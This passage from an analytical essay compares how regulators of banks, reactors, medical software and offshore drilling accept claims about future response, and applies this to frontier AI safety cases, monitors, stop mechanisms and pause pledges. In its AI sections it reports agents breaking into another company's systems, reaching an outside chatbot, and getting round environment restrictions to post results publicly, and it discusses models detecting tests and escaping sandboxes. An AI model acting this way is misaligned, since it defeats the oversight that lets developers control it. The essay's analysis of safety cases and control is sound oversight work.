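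The reconnection delay in the payday example is also realistic. Participants acknowledged that getting outside assurance that it was safe to reconnect might take longer than both their own tolerances and the committee's allowed. Mackinnon and Benjamin add that it isn't possible to rehearse every decision and that the right response will always depend on judgment.

In October 2025, the three authorities jointly published the Bank of England's *Effective practices* (2025), on recovery from cyber attacks. According to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish effective practices on cyber response and recovery capabilities* (2025), the more mature firms now set limits by the value, volume and type of payment, and by who is waiting for the money, as well as by duration.

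The FCA's *Operational resilience* (March 2026) reviews firms' self-assessments a year after the deadline. The FCA is favourable overall, having found strong engagement and investment in protected back-ups and standby data centres. It also acknowledges that many firms would find it hard to stay within tolerance after a severe cyber attack or a major failure at a supplier, and says firms should be testing scenarios like the 2025 outages at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare.

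Law firms' summaries of the FCA's findings include its criticisms. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings from multi-firm review on operational resilience* (2026) describes firms that said there was no scenario from which they couldn't recover, but gave no evidence of having tested this with severe enough scenarios. The FCA was concerned that such a statement couldn't give boards the assurance they needed. HFW's *FCA publishes insights and observations on operational resilience a year on* adds that some firms reported few or no vulnerabilities with similarly little evidence. The FCA praised other firms for testing scenarios that would breach their tolerances and writing down how they planned to improve.

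In a regime built around future response, several firms told the FCA that there was no scenario they couldn't recover from. The FCA judged this open-ended claim about adaptation a weakness, and looked more favourably on firms that admitted there were scenarios they would fail. This is fairly direct evidence of how regulators elsewhere would treat such a claim, though we don't know how many firms made it or what the FCA did about it afterwards.

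Other findings concern adaptive capacity more directly. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes insights and observations in relation to operational resilience* (2026) notes that firms' maps focused largely on technology and should also cover people, facilities and processes. Some firms had little evidence that they had tested how they would communicate in an incident or planned for the loss of their usual channels. A firm that maps its servers in detail but not its people will have little evidence about how staff would improvise when the servers fail.

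CIR Magazine's *Incoming FCA rules prompt call to test cyber response* reports that stricter deadlines for reporting incidents take effect in March 2027. Supervisors will then have more real failures to compare with firms' promises about how they would respond.

### Emergency exercises and spare pumps at US reactors

American reactor operators have been rehearsing for much longer. Before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a reactor, it must find reasonable assurance that the company and the local authorities can and will protect people adequately in a radiological emergency. On its own, that claim is nearly open-ended. The NRC's emergency planning rules, in Part 50 of its regulations, break it into smaller claims, some with time limits.

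Plant staff must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of having indications that the plant has crossed one of a set of agreed danger levels. They must then be able to notify state and local authorities within another 15 minutes. Many of these levels apply regardless of what caused the instrument reading.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, publishes the scoring rules in its *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline*, which the NRC uses. Each time a team has to classify an emergency, notify the authorities or recommend how to protect the public, it has one opportunity to succeed, and it must be accurate and on time. The plant's score is its success rate over the previous two years in drills, exercises and any real emergencies.

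A score below 90% moves the plant from green to white, and one below 70% moves it to yellow, with closer inspection at each step. A plant whose teams got 109 of 120 opportunities right in two years would score 90.8% and stay green, but two more mistakes would lower its score to 89.2% and turn it white. To stop a plant from sending its best team every time, a second indicator measures the share of key emergency staff who have taken part in a drill, exercise or real event in the same period, with thresholds of 80% and 60%.

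The NRC has also tried to prevent rehearsed responses. Companies hold a major exercise every two years and must vary the scenario over an eight-year cycle. The scenarios in each cycle must include an attack on the site, an emergency that escalates quickly, and an emergency with no significant release of radiation, presumably so that teams don't learn to expect a release. In effect, the rules prohibit scenarios that let participants guess what comes next.

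If the NRC finds that preparedness no longer gives reasonable assurance, and the company doesn't correct the problems within four months, the NRC must decide whether to shut the reactor down or take other action. For a lesser shortfall, the NRC sends more inspectors.

The score measures only whether people classify emergencies correctly and quickly make the right calls. That is valuable, but a team could do both perfectly and the core could still melt. The rules on keeping the core cool changed after the accident at Fukushima in Japan.

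In March 2011, a tsunami larger than the Fukushima Daiichi plant could withstand flooded its emergency generators. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down. Regulators made plants reassess their flood and earthquake hazards, and the NRC also added a requirement that depends less on a list of design events. In a 2012 order and then a permanent rule in 2019 (section 50.155 of the same regulations), it told companies to assume that a natural event has already cut off all alternating-current power and the plant's normal access to cooling water. Under those conditions, the company must be able to maintain or restore cooling of the core and the spent fuel, and keep the containment working.

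The industry's answer, called FLEX, has three stages. Operators first rely on installed equipment such as batteries. They then connect portable pumps and generators stored on the site, and finally receive more equipment from outside, including from two national depots in Memphis and Phoenix that aim to deliver within 24 hours. Each plant has its own timings. For example, if the batteries last eight hours and a crew needs five to connect a generator, the plant has a three-hour margin. An inspector can check the battery calculation and watch the crew connect the generator.

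Like the bank that rehearses losing its main system, the company can't list every way to lose power, but it can say what it would do without any. The equipment has to survive whatever caused the loss, though, so the company still needs a list of hazards to protect it from. The 2019 rule requires reasonable protection for the equipment only against natural events as large as those the plant's designers assumed. NRC staff had wanted protection against the newly estimated hazards where these were worse, but the commissioners removed that requirement by three votes to two. In principle, a flood larger than the designers assumed could therefore disable a pump bought for accidents beyond the plant's design. Many plants did examine the newer estimates under a separate NRC request, so the gap in protection is probably smaller in practice than the rule allows.

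Any of this may change soon, because in May 2025 the US president ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations wholesale, with final rules due by November 2026, and to revise the oversight programme that uses these scores.

### Medical software with permission to change

A reactor company has to show the NRC that it can respond when outside conditions change, whereas a maker of AI-enabled medical software usually wants to change the product itself. Normally, the maker has to send the FDA a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, then wait for an answer. Software that improves with each retraining could therefore need a long series of submissions.

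Congress created an alternative in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make the changes it describes without asking again. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled software, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

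- a description of the planned changes, which should be few and specific enough to test;
- a protocol for making each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update reaches users;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

Suppose a company sells software that finds collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays, and the FDA cleared it for images from two makes of X-ray machine. (The example and its numbers are invented.) The plan allows the company to retrain the software for other makes. Before each release, the company will test the new version on 2,000 images not used in training. The new version must find at least 92% of collapsed lungs and give false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy images, and it must meet both limits separately for men, women and patients over 70.

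If the new version finds 94% overall but only 89% in patients over 70, it fails, and the company can't release it on the grounds that the average went up. If it passes every test, the company can release it the day the results come in. In effect, the FDA has then approved a product that didn't exist when it made its decision.

Most of the ways this product might need to change lie outside the plan:

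- *A new purpose.* The company discovers that the software is also rather good at spotting tumours. It needs a new submission, because the FDA wants changes under a plan to stay within the device's intended use.
- *New patients.* Paediatric wards ask for it. The plan covers adults, so the company can't simply retrain on children's images and release the result.
- *A different test.* Engineers find that the 2,000 images contain too few mild cases. Improving the test is plainly a good idea, but it changes the protocol that the FDA authorised, which will generally mean going back to the agency.
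- *A failure nobody foresaw.* A hospital starts compressing its images in a new way, and the software begins to miss collapsed lungs. The company can warn users or withdraw the product. If the repair is a significant change that isn't in the plan, it needs the FDA's authorisation first.

A predetermined change control plan is a claim about future response, but only to needs that the company has already foreseen. The FDA can accept the plan without believing that the company will deal well with surprises, which it handles through other duties, such as reporting serious injuries and recalls. The law does let the FDA require the company to notify it if a device doesn't work as intended under the plan. If the company goes ahead with a significant change that the plan doesn't cover, or skips part of the protocol, it is selling an unauthorised device and the FDA can take enforcement action.

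The guidance even allows software to update itself automatically, or differently at each hospital, if the plan specifies this. This is real adaptation, but the company can make only changes that stay within the limits and pass the tests the FDA has approved.

### BP's half a million barrels a day

On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, destroying the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killing eleven people. Oil flowed for 87 days. BP had an approved plan for this kind of event. It had stated in its filings that its contractors had the capacity to recover 491,721 barrels of oil a day from the water, about three times the 162,000 barrels a day it had calculated as the well's worst case.

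Federal scientists later estimated that the well released about 4.9 million barrels, starting at around 62,000 a day and falling to 53,000. Their *Oil Budget Calculator* (2010) also estimated where the oil went. The daily figures below average each total over the 87 days.

| | Total barrels | Barrels a day | Share of the claimed daily capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity BP claimed | – | 491,721 | 100% |
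| Oil the skimmers recovered | about 160,000 | about 1,800 | 0.4% |
| Oil and water the skimmers lifted | about 826,000 | about 9,500 | 1.9% |
| Oil that crews burned at sea | about 260,000 | about 3,000 | 0.6% |
| Oil captured at the well | about 820,000 | about 9,400 | 1.9% |

Skimming and burning together removed about 420,000 barrels over the whole spill, less than BP had said its contractors could recover in a day.

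If BP's stated capacity of 491,721 barrels a day had been real, the skimmers could have recovered a full day's flow of 62,000 barrels in about three hours, but they recovered around 3% of the oil. The comparison is slightly unfair to BP, because capacity isn't a forecast, nobody could have recovered more oil than the well released, and some of the oil evaporated or never reached the surface.

Most of the gap comes from how the regulations required companies to calculate capacity. An operator took the manufacturer's rated pumping speed for each skimmer, multiplied it by 24 hours, and kept 20% of the result to allow for darkness, bad weather and other difficulties. A skimmer rated at 1,000 barrels an hour therefore counted for 4,800 barrels a day. The operator then added up the figures for all its skimmers. The formula doesn't account for how much oil a skimmer can reach. Oil from a deep well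 spreads into thin, broken patches over a huge area, so a skimmer's crew spends much of the day searching for oil or pumping seawater.

The Minerals Management Service, which approved the plan, could confirm that BP had followed the formula by checking that 491,721 was more than 162,000. The regulations also required exercises, including one of the entire plan at least every three years. Such exercises can show that managers know their roles and that boats and booms arrive. But a company cannot spill half a million barrels of oil for practice, so nobody had tested the 491,721 figure, which mattered most.

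Probably no one at the agency read the plan closely. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) found in *Deep Water* that the plan listed walruses among the species at risk, although none live in the Gulf, and named a wildlife expert who had died several years earlier. Other large oil companies had very similar plans, some of which also listed walruses. The regulator could learn little about any one company from plans this similar, and general audits have the same problem.

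BP's people did eventually adapt. Engineers built and modified equipment to capture oil at the well, a mile below the surface, and after several failures they collected about five times as much as the skimmers. A new cap stopped the flow on 15 July 2010. If BP had told the regulator in 2009 that its engineers were capable and would find some way to stop a blowout, the claim would have been correct, but oil would still have flowed into the Gulf for 87 days. Later in 2010, the government required operators to show, before drilling, that they had access to equipment for containing a deepwater blowout.

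So a bounded claim can be entirely wrong. BP's claim had a number, a unit and a time, which made it more specific than anything in the NHS's incident plans. But BP set the limit in terms of equipment when it should have used the oil left in the water, and its evidence was a calculation. A payments firm that worked out its recovery time by adding up figures from its suppliers' brochures would be in the same position.

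### Has any regulator accepted an open-ended claim?

There are several apparent exceptions, some fairly convincing, to the generalization that regulators accept bounded response claims and reject open-ended ones.

Official language is often open-ended. The Bank of England says that financial firms must have robust plans to deliver important services "no matter the disruption", although the underlying rules cover only severe but plausible scenarios. The NRC's "reasonable assurance" is similar in that it states a broad purpose, while the company has to prove something narrower.

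The FCA comes closer to a real exception. It admits that firms can't predict some disruptions, so their tests won't cover them. It then says that a firm which has improved its procedures and tested them in a variety of scenarios should be able to "effectively translate that effort" to an unpredictable one. This inference from listed to unlisted conditions is a major difficulty in arguing for adaptive capacity, and the FCA makes it in a single sentence, without evidence. The claim is probably true to some extent, but the FCA doesn't let a firm offer it in place of test results, and still expects a report if the firm misses its tolerance for any reason.

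Some rules let people improvise. An American reactor operator may depart from the plant's licence in an emergency if the action is immediately necessary to protect the public, no action within the licence would obviously work as well, and a senior licensed operator approves. An aircraft's pilot in command may similarly depart from the flight rules. These provisions allow for written procedures sometimes being wrong, much as EUROCONTROL argued. They don't show that a regulator has judged anyone's improvisation good enough, because every plant and pilot has this permission regardless of how well they improvise.

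Regulators already accept open-ended adaptation when they license airline captains. The authority expects a captain to handle situations that no examiner has thought of, and passengers rely on this every day. She qualifies through exams, flying hours and simulator checks, all of which cover chosen tasks, so the authority is inferring a general ability from a limited sample.

Regulators accept such claims about pilots under conditions that an organisation would struggle to meet. Many thousands of pilots have done much the same job after much the same training, so there is a long record of how licensed pilots cope with surprises. An authority can also retest a captain every few months and take her licence away. Her skill adds to the bounded claims but doesn't replace any of them. A manufacturer still has to show that a twin-engined airliner can climb safely after losing an engine on take-off,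 however skilled the captain is.

None of the four regimes accepts a company's general ability to cope in place of a stated limit. Regulators still rely on that ability when a bank meets an attack it never rehearsed or a crew has to connect a pump in a way the manual doesn't describe. But they treat it as a reserve, and ask the company to prove that it can stay within the stated limit.

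## What do frontier AI safety cases already say about the future?

Regulators of banks, reactors and medical software accept a company's claims about how it will respond to future events when it states a limit and shows that it can stay within it. Frontier AI developers and researchers have published similar promises, but mostly in templates, worked examples and company policies. Finished safety cases are rare, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan described the whole debate as still "nascent" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026).

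### Arguments about the model as it is now

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and that a safety case is one way to do so. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two forms a safety case for misuse could take. The developer can argue that a model lacks the ability to help anyone do serious harm. Once the model has that ability, the developer has to argue that safeguards keep the risk tolerably low.

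An argument from inability includes no commitment about future response. It can be very convincing and still go out of date without any change to the model. Suppose testers show in March that a model can't carry out a serious cyber attack. In June, an outside programmer publishes software that lets the same model use more tools and check its own work, which makes it able to carry out such an attack. The March tests were accurate, but nobody should rely on them after June.

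Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has planned a series of projects to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that exist, focusing on autonomy and loss of control. Sketching a case early is sensible because researchers can learn which evidence is missing while they still have time to collect it. But a sketch for a future model is still an argument about that model in one context, and it doesn't commit anyone to act when the context changes.

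### Dynamic safety cases

In a dynamic safety case, the developer ties claims to monitored data and revises them when the data or the system change. Self-adaptive software changes its own configuration while running, so its engineers needed something like this long before frontier AI developers did. For example, an underwater survey robot that loses a sensor might slow down and rely on the ones that still work. A safety case written before the dive would then describe a configuration the robot no longer has. The engineers therefore leave parts of the argument open, and the software fills them with new evidence each time it adapts.

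The indicators come from automated driving. UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles, recommends safety performance indicators, each of which ties a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. Suppose a company claims that its cars leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres of room in 99.9% of passes. If the fleet passes 10,000 cyclists in a month, the claim allows ten closer passes. If the cars record thirty, the claim is false even though no cyclist has been hurt, and the company has to address the problem before someone is injured.

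*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes using these methods for frontier models. Software would compare the argument with current data and partly automate its revision. The paper demonstrates the approach on a template about a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks. It also cautions that the original argument still has to be right, particularly for the most severe risks. This limit is important because an AI developer, unlike a driving company that can learn from thirty close passes, may not get thirty near misses before a catastrophe.

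### How a monitored number can reopen a claim

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example of a claim that depends on a number the developer keeps recalculating. Several of the writers worked at AISI, and the paper follows AISI's five-step process for evaluating safeguards, which starts by defining the threat and ends with a safety case.

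The hypothetical developer offers an AI assistant over the internet and runs it on its own servers. Its top claim is that the assistant doesn't increase the risk of large-scale harm above a threshold, T. The people it worries about are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer pays a red team, people whose job is to try to get past the safeguards, and measures how much time they need. It then estimates the yearly risk from misuse:

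*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

Here *a* is the expected number of serious attempts in a year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. *p(t)* is the chance that someone succeeds after spending time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how much time people are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success per attempt. The developer calculates *R* with and without the assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

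Safeguards count as a delay in the calculation. If they add three weeks to work that would otherwise take five, a person who puts in eight weeks is as likely to succeed as they would have been after five weeks with an assistant that had no safeguards.

With invented numbers, suppose experts expect 20 attempts a year and £1 billion of damage from each success. If the average chance of success is 0.1% without the assistant and 0.2% with it, the yearly risk rises from £20 million to £40 million, so the assistant adds £20 million. The developer has set T at £50 million of added risk. The indicator then works like this:

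1. Before release, the developer forecasts the added risk a month ahead, on the pessimistic assumption that the safeguards suddenly stop working. The forecast is £25 million, so the claim that it stays below T is true.
2. The red team keeps working after release. In the tenth week it finds a weakness, and the developer's new forecast is £60 million.
3. The claim about the forecast is now false. The claim that the safeguards keep misuse risk below T depended on it, and the top claim depended on that, so both lose their support. Nobody has yet come to harm.
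4. The developer repairs the safeguards or restricts access to the assistant.
5. The red team tests the changed assistant. If the forecast falls to £30 million, the developer adds the new evidence to the case and can make the claim again.

This is better than a review every five years, the legal minimum for an offshore operator. But the forecast covers only one route to harm. The case's separate claim that the assistant can't raise the risk above T by any other route is based on expert judgment. If the assistant turned out to help with a different kind of attack, the red team wouldn't be testing for it and the forecast would stay at £25 million. The case therefore depends on experts having found every important route, just as the insulin pump argument depended on the hazard log being complete.

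Clymer and colleagues want the red team to spend months searching in its own way, with the same resources as a novice, so it may well find a weakness that nobody had listed. It is much less likely to find an unlisted kind of harm, because the developer pays it to fulfil a set of requests that experts chose in advance. A developer could widen the set, but someone would still have to choose what to include.

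The forecast is also unreliable. Clymer and colleagues call their risk calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they warn that very cautious estimates could "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. A company that has withdrawn its product twice because of false alarms will probably dispute the next warning.

### One month to respond

The misuse case works only if the developer acts in time. Clymer and colleagues assume the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within one month. They say the month is arbitrary and stands in for a conservative estimate of how long a real developer would need.

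They check the deadline by simulating the worst case, in which a way round all the safeguards suddenly appears and can't be closed. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, because a novice's attempt takes a long time. A one-month response would leave two months to spare.

The developer also has to notice the problem within those two months, since its month to respond starts only when it identifies the risk. If the red team finds the weakness after five weeks, the response ends about nine weeks after the weakness appeared, which is soon enough, but if the red team takes ten weeks, the response ends after more than fourteen, when the risk has already passed the threshold. The simulation also assumes that a new weakness doesn't change how often people attempt misuse. If news of the weakness led to more attempts, the risk would reach the threshold sooner.

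It is also unclear when the month begins. Clymer and colleagues' summary starts it when the developer sees risk *increasing towards* the threshold. Their full safety case starts it when the developer identifies risk *above* the threshold, which could leave people exposed to an unacceptable risk for up to a month. The rest of the argument works only with the earlier start, because it relies on the forecast to give a month's warning. A regulator would want the wording settled before accepting the claim.

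The fallback is the best part of the argument. A developer doesn't have to invent a repair within a month because it can restrict access to the assistant instead, which takes much less ingenuity than BP's engineers needed in the Gulf of Mexico. Restricting access can't take back information that people already have, and a developer that has released its model for anyone to download can't do this at all. But a company can plan and rehearse restricting access without knowing what will go wrong.

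The evidence that the developer would do it is much weaker. The safety case's only evidence that the developer will correct deployments within a month is the developer's own policy of doing so. The claim that the safeguards will stay in place also rests mainly on the developer's commitments. A policy is some evidence of intention, but it doesn't show that the engineers can meet the deadline or that executives will approve the loss of revenue. In a footnote, Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practise their response in drills before release. The safety case should include the results of those drills.

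Clymer and colleagues accept that a month would be too slow if a person could do large-scale damage within a few days of getting past the safeguards, and they leave such threats to future research. Their case also covers only people who misuse a model. A developer would need different deadlines for a model that takes harmful actions by itself.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI addressed that second problem in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that making safety cases as rigorous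 as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard because each new level of capability brings emergent complexity. In other words, the system can acquire new hazards as it improves, so a complete hazard log wouldn't stay complete.

Much of the advice is about preventing trouble through better training data, stronger isolation and closer monitoring. But the guidelines also say what should happen after a run has begun. The news site Wallstreetcn gives a full account in an article by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

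- If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically.
- If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, the company immediately starts a plan to pause all the runs concerned.
- After a serious incident, researchers investigate the cause, and the company publishes its findings and the improvements it will make.

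The automatic pause is a strong promise because it works even if the person on call doesn't respond. The pause plan is close to a dynamic safety case, since it reopens the argument when a defeater appears, even one that nobody had listed beforehand. However, somebody has to recognise that the new problem matters. This is fairly easy with a security hole, but it would be much harder to agree that a slight change in a model's behaviour invalidates a safety case, especially halfway through an expensive run.

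OpenAI tries to prepare for such disagreements. Before a run, a colleague writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the safety case and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. A dissenter who knows the system may well think of hazards that its designers missed. But this improves the list of hazards before the run, and like the expert review of the insulin pump, it is evidence about the people who looked for hazards.

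The monitoring has the same limit as the misuse case. OpenAI wants it to catch known types of misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against the developer's intentions, and to accept some false alarms in order to miss few real cases. It also wants developers to track whether models can tell that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block further progress, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. That indicator is well chosen, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than elsewhere, but someone had to think of it first. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), a commentary that broadly welcomes the guidelines, expresses concern about their reliance on listing risks and doubt that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

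The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how OpenAI's staff and customers use the finished model. OpenAI described a wider process on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). By then it had introduced safety cases, and a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before public release. These reviews are another form of advance approval, and they show little about how quickly the company would act if a model that had passed them all began to cause harm.

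### About an hour to stop a run

OpenAI has given figures for how quickly it responds to worrying activity during research. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into another company's systems, it set two 30-minute limits for dealing with such activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In November it introduced Control Room, a central service that must authorise every request a research job makes for model output. A job in which the model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. When someone orders a job to stop, Control Room rejects its later requests, and the last output arrives within 35 seconds (Raj, *Stopped in 35 secs*, 2026).

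| Step | Time limit | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| The monitoring system sends an alert | 30 minutes (an aim) | The system picks up a concern |
| Staff pause the activity, unless they can show that the alert is false | 30 minutes | The alert |
| The model stops producing output for the job | 35 seconds | The order to stop |

If every step takes the maximum time allowed, the model stops about an hour after the system first detects a concern. This is much closer to a bounded response claim than anything in OpenAI's September guidelines. An outsider could test parts of it, for example by raising a false alarm at 3 a.m. and timing the staff's response.

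But the limits all apply to the company's actions rather than to the harm. BP made a similar mistake when it stated the capacity of its skimmers instead of the amount of oil they would leave in the water. Whether an hour is short enough depends on what an agent could do in that time and how long it had been active before the system detected it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds exclude both detection and the decision to intervene, and that OpenAI hasn't published independent test results. Cutting off the model also might not stop an ordinary program that the agent has already started on another machine.

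In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers of critical systems need to understand the critical components almost completely, and that this isn't feasible for AI. They would therefore trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems, some of which engineers can understand and check thoroughly. On this view, a system's resilience comes from its structure, including the guards that act when something leaves the safe range. The people who run the system may also adapt well, but the safety argument should depend on them as little as possible.

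The stop mechanism in Control Room fits this view rather well. OpenAI put it in the part of its infrastructure with the fewest and most uniform code paths, because research jobs change too often to hold critical protections. If Control Room fails, the default is to refuse requests. An engineer could check a mechanism like this without understanding the model.

The decision to stop can come from a second AI model that monitors the training of frontier models, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that guards often need AI to perceive their surroundings, and this monitor is a clear example. A reactor guard can read a temperature, but no simple instrument measures whether an agent is doing something it shouldn't. OpenAI credits the monitor with one known success, catching an agent that reached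 an outside chatbot in September, but there is no count of its failures.

OpenAI also relies on defence in depth, so that if one layer of protection fails, another can limit the harm or raise the alarm. The benefit depends on whether the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose the sandbox, which isolates the model from other systems, and the monitor each fail to stop one dangerous action in a hundred. If their failures are independent, both fail one time in ten thousand, but if the cleverest one per cent of actions defeat both, both fail one time in a hundred. Shared failures are a realistic worry because OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* acknowledges that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. That growth could plausibly also make them better at escaping a sandbox.

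### Promises to pause

A company can also promise to stop developing more capable models until its safeguards catch up. Anthropic made such a promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework introduced in 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

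Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that it had hoped for and, in a statement reported by Firstpost, also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Its main argument was that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

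This argument is serious because if a careful company stops and nobody follows, the most capable models may come from companies that take fewer precautions. But competition also makes pausing harder, and a promise to pause is most useful when pausing is hard. A regulator who had relied on the pledge would have lost it just as the pressure on Anthropic increased. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now saw little value in any developer's promises. Others may reasonably think better of a company that openly withdraws a promise and explains why than of one that keeps it on paper and ignores it.

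The change matters for a safety case even if Anthropic was right to make it. Suppose a developer had argued in January 2026 that its models were acceptably safe partly because it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. By the end of February, that premise would have been false. The developer would have created the defeater by editing its own policy, without any new hazard appearing or any monitor raising an alert. The one-month promise in the misuse case has the same problem, since the main evidence for it is also a policy.

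METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers may update their policies as they learn more about the risks, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company expects its approach to evolve. Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four times in the 134 days after version 3.0, reaching version 3.4 by July 2026. Many of these changes may be improvements, and a policy that nobody could revise would soon be useless. The problem is that the company decides on the changes alone. By contrast, an offshore operator can't make a material change to its safety case until the authority accepts it, and a medical software maker has to go back to the FDA to change the tests in its change control plan.

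Developers have also paused training without having promised to. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, at what it called "a real competitive cost", and resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. These pauses are evidence that the companies can stop and are sometimes willing to, and better evidence than a written pledge. But a regulator can't infer from them how bad things would have to get before either company stopped again, or how long it would stop for.

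OpenAI has since proposed tying that decision to a measurement. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's logarithmic scale and a later model about 0.76, and that the company expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68.

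This would turn a vague promise to be careful into an indicator with a threshold. But a developer could easily stay within the threshold and still miss the danger, because a model that reasons step by step can become more capable without its perplexity falling. Pachocki lists this weakness and proposes using other measurements as well. For now, the scores come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI hasn't said who would enforce the limits, and neither Pachocki's post nor the press coverage of it mentions another developer that has agreed to them.

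## How could a claim about adaptation be stated for a frontier AI developer?

The simplest claim a developer could make is "we will adapt to unforeseen failures". OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) comes close to making it. During limited use by staff, a model that could work by itself for very long periods behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer also needs close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back.

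This is sensible advice, and the episode is decent evidence that the company can learn from a surprise. But OpenAI doesn't say how quickly it would pause next time, or how much harm pausing would prevent.

### A claim that only a disaster could refute

Suppose a developer simply claims in its safety case that it can adapt, and one of its AI agents then causes trouble. The claim holds if the company repairs the fault in a day. It also holds if the repair takes three months, though the company has then adapted slowly. It holds even if customers lose money, provided the company then compensates them and changes its procedures. Only a failure from which the company never recovered would clearly count against the claim, and a regulator can't wait for that.

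In OpenAI's own account, the model got round the restrictions on its working environment and submitted its results to a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. Under the simple claim, this could count as a success, because the company responded quickly, or as a failure, because it couldn't take the information back.

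No accident that a company survives can refute its claim to be adaptable. Safety researchers have argued about a pessimistic theory with the same defect, Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents theory, which holds that complex, tightly coupled systems are prone to failure. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a record without such accidents can't refute the theory, because one could still happen.

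A long record of good recoveries should still raise a regulator's confidence somewhat. But the regulator also has to know when to refuse or withdraw permission, and it can't determine that from the simple claim.

### The same promise with a limit

The developer could instead promise this: "If one of our agents acts outside its authorised scope, for whatever reason, we will cut off its access within ten hours, and losses will stay below £1.2 million." The figures here and in the rest of the example are invented. Several terms need fixing before anyone could test the promise:

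- *Authorised scope* means a list, written before the job starts, of the systems, data and actions that the agent may use. If staff wrote the list afterwards, they could always make it fit.
- *Access* covers the agent's passwords, network connections and computing power, along with any program it has started on another machine.
- *Within ten hours* runs from the first unauthorised action. If the clock started at the first alert, a developer could meet its deadline by noticing nothing.
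- *Losses* include those of customers and strangers as well as the developer's own.

The promise takes effect when the agent leaves its scope, whether or not anyone has found harm. This matters because, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) explains, a developer may see its model help someone with a weapon, or see a copy of the model leave its servers, and never see the harm that follows elsewhere. The paper supports escalating an incident before harm is confirmed if the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the route to the harm and the harm itself. It finds that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require reports only after harm has occurred.

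### Four steps and a deadline

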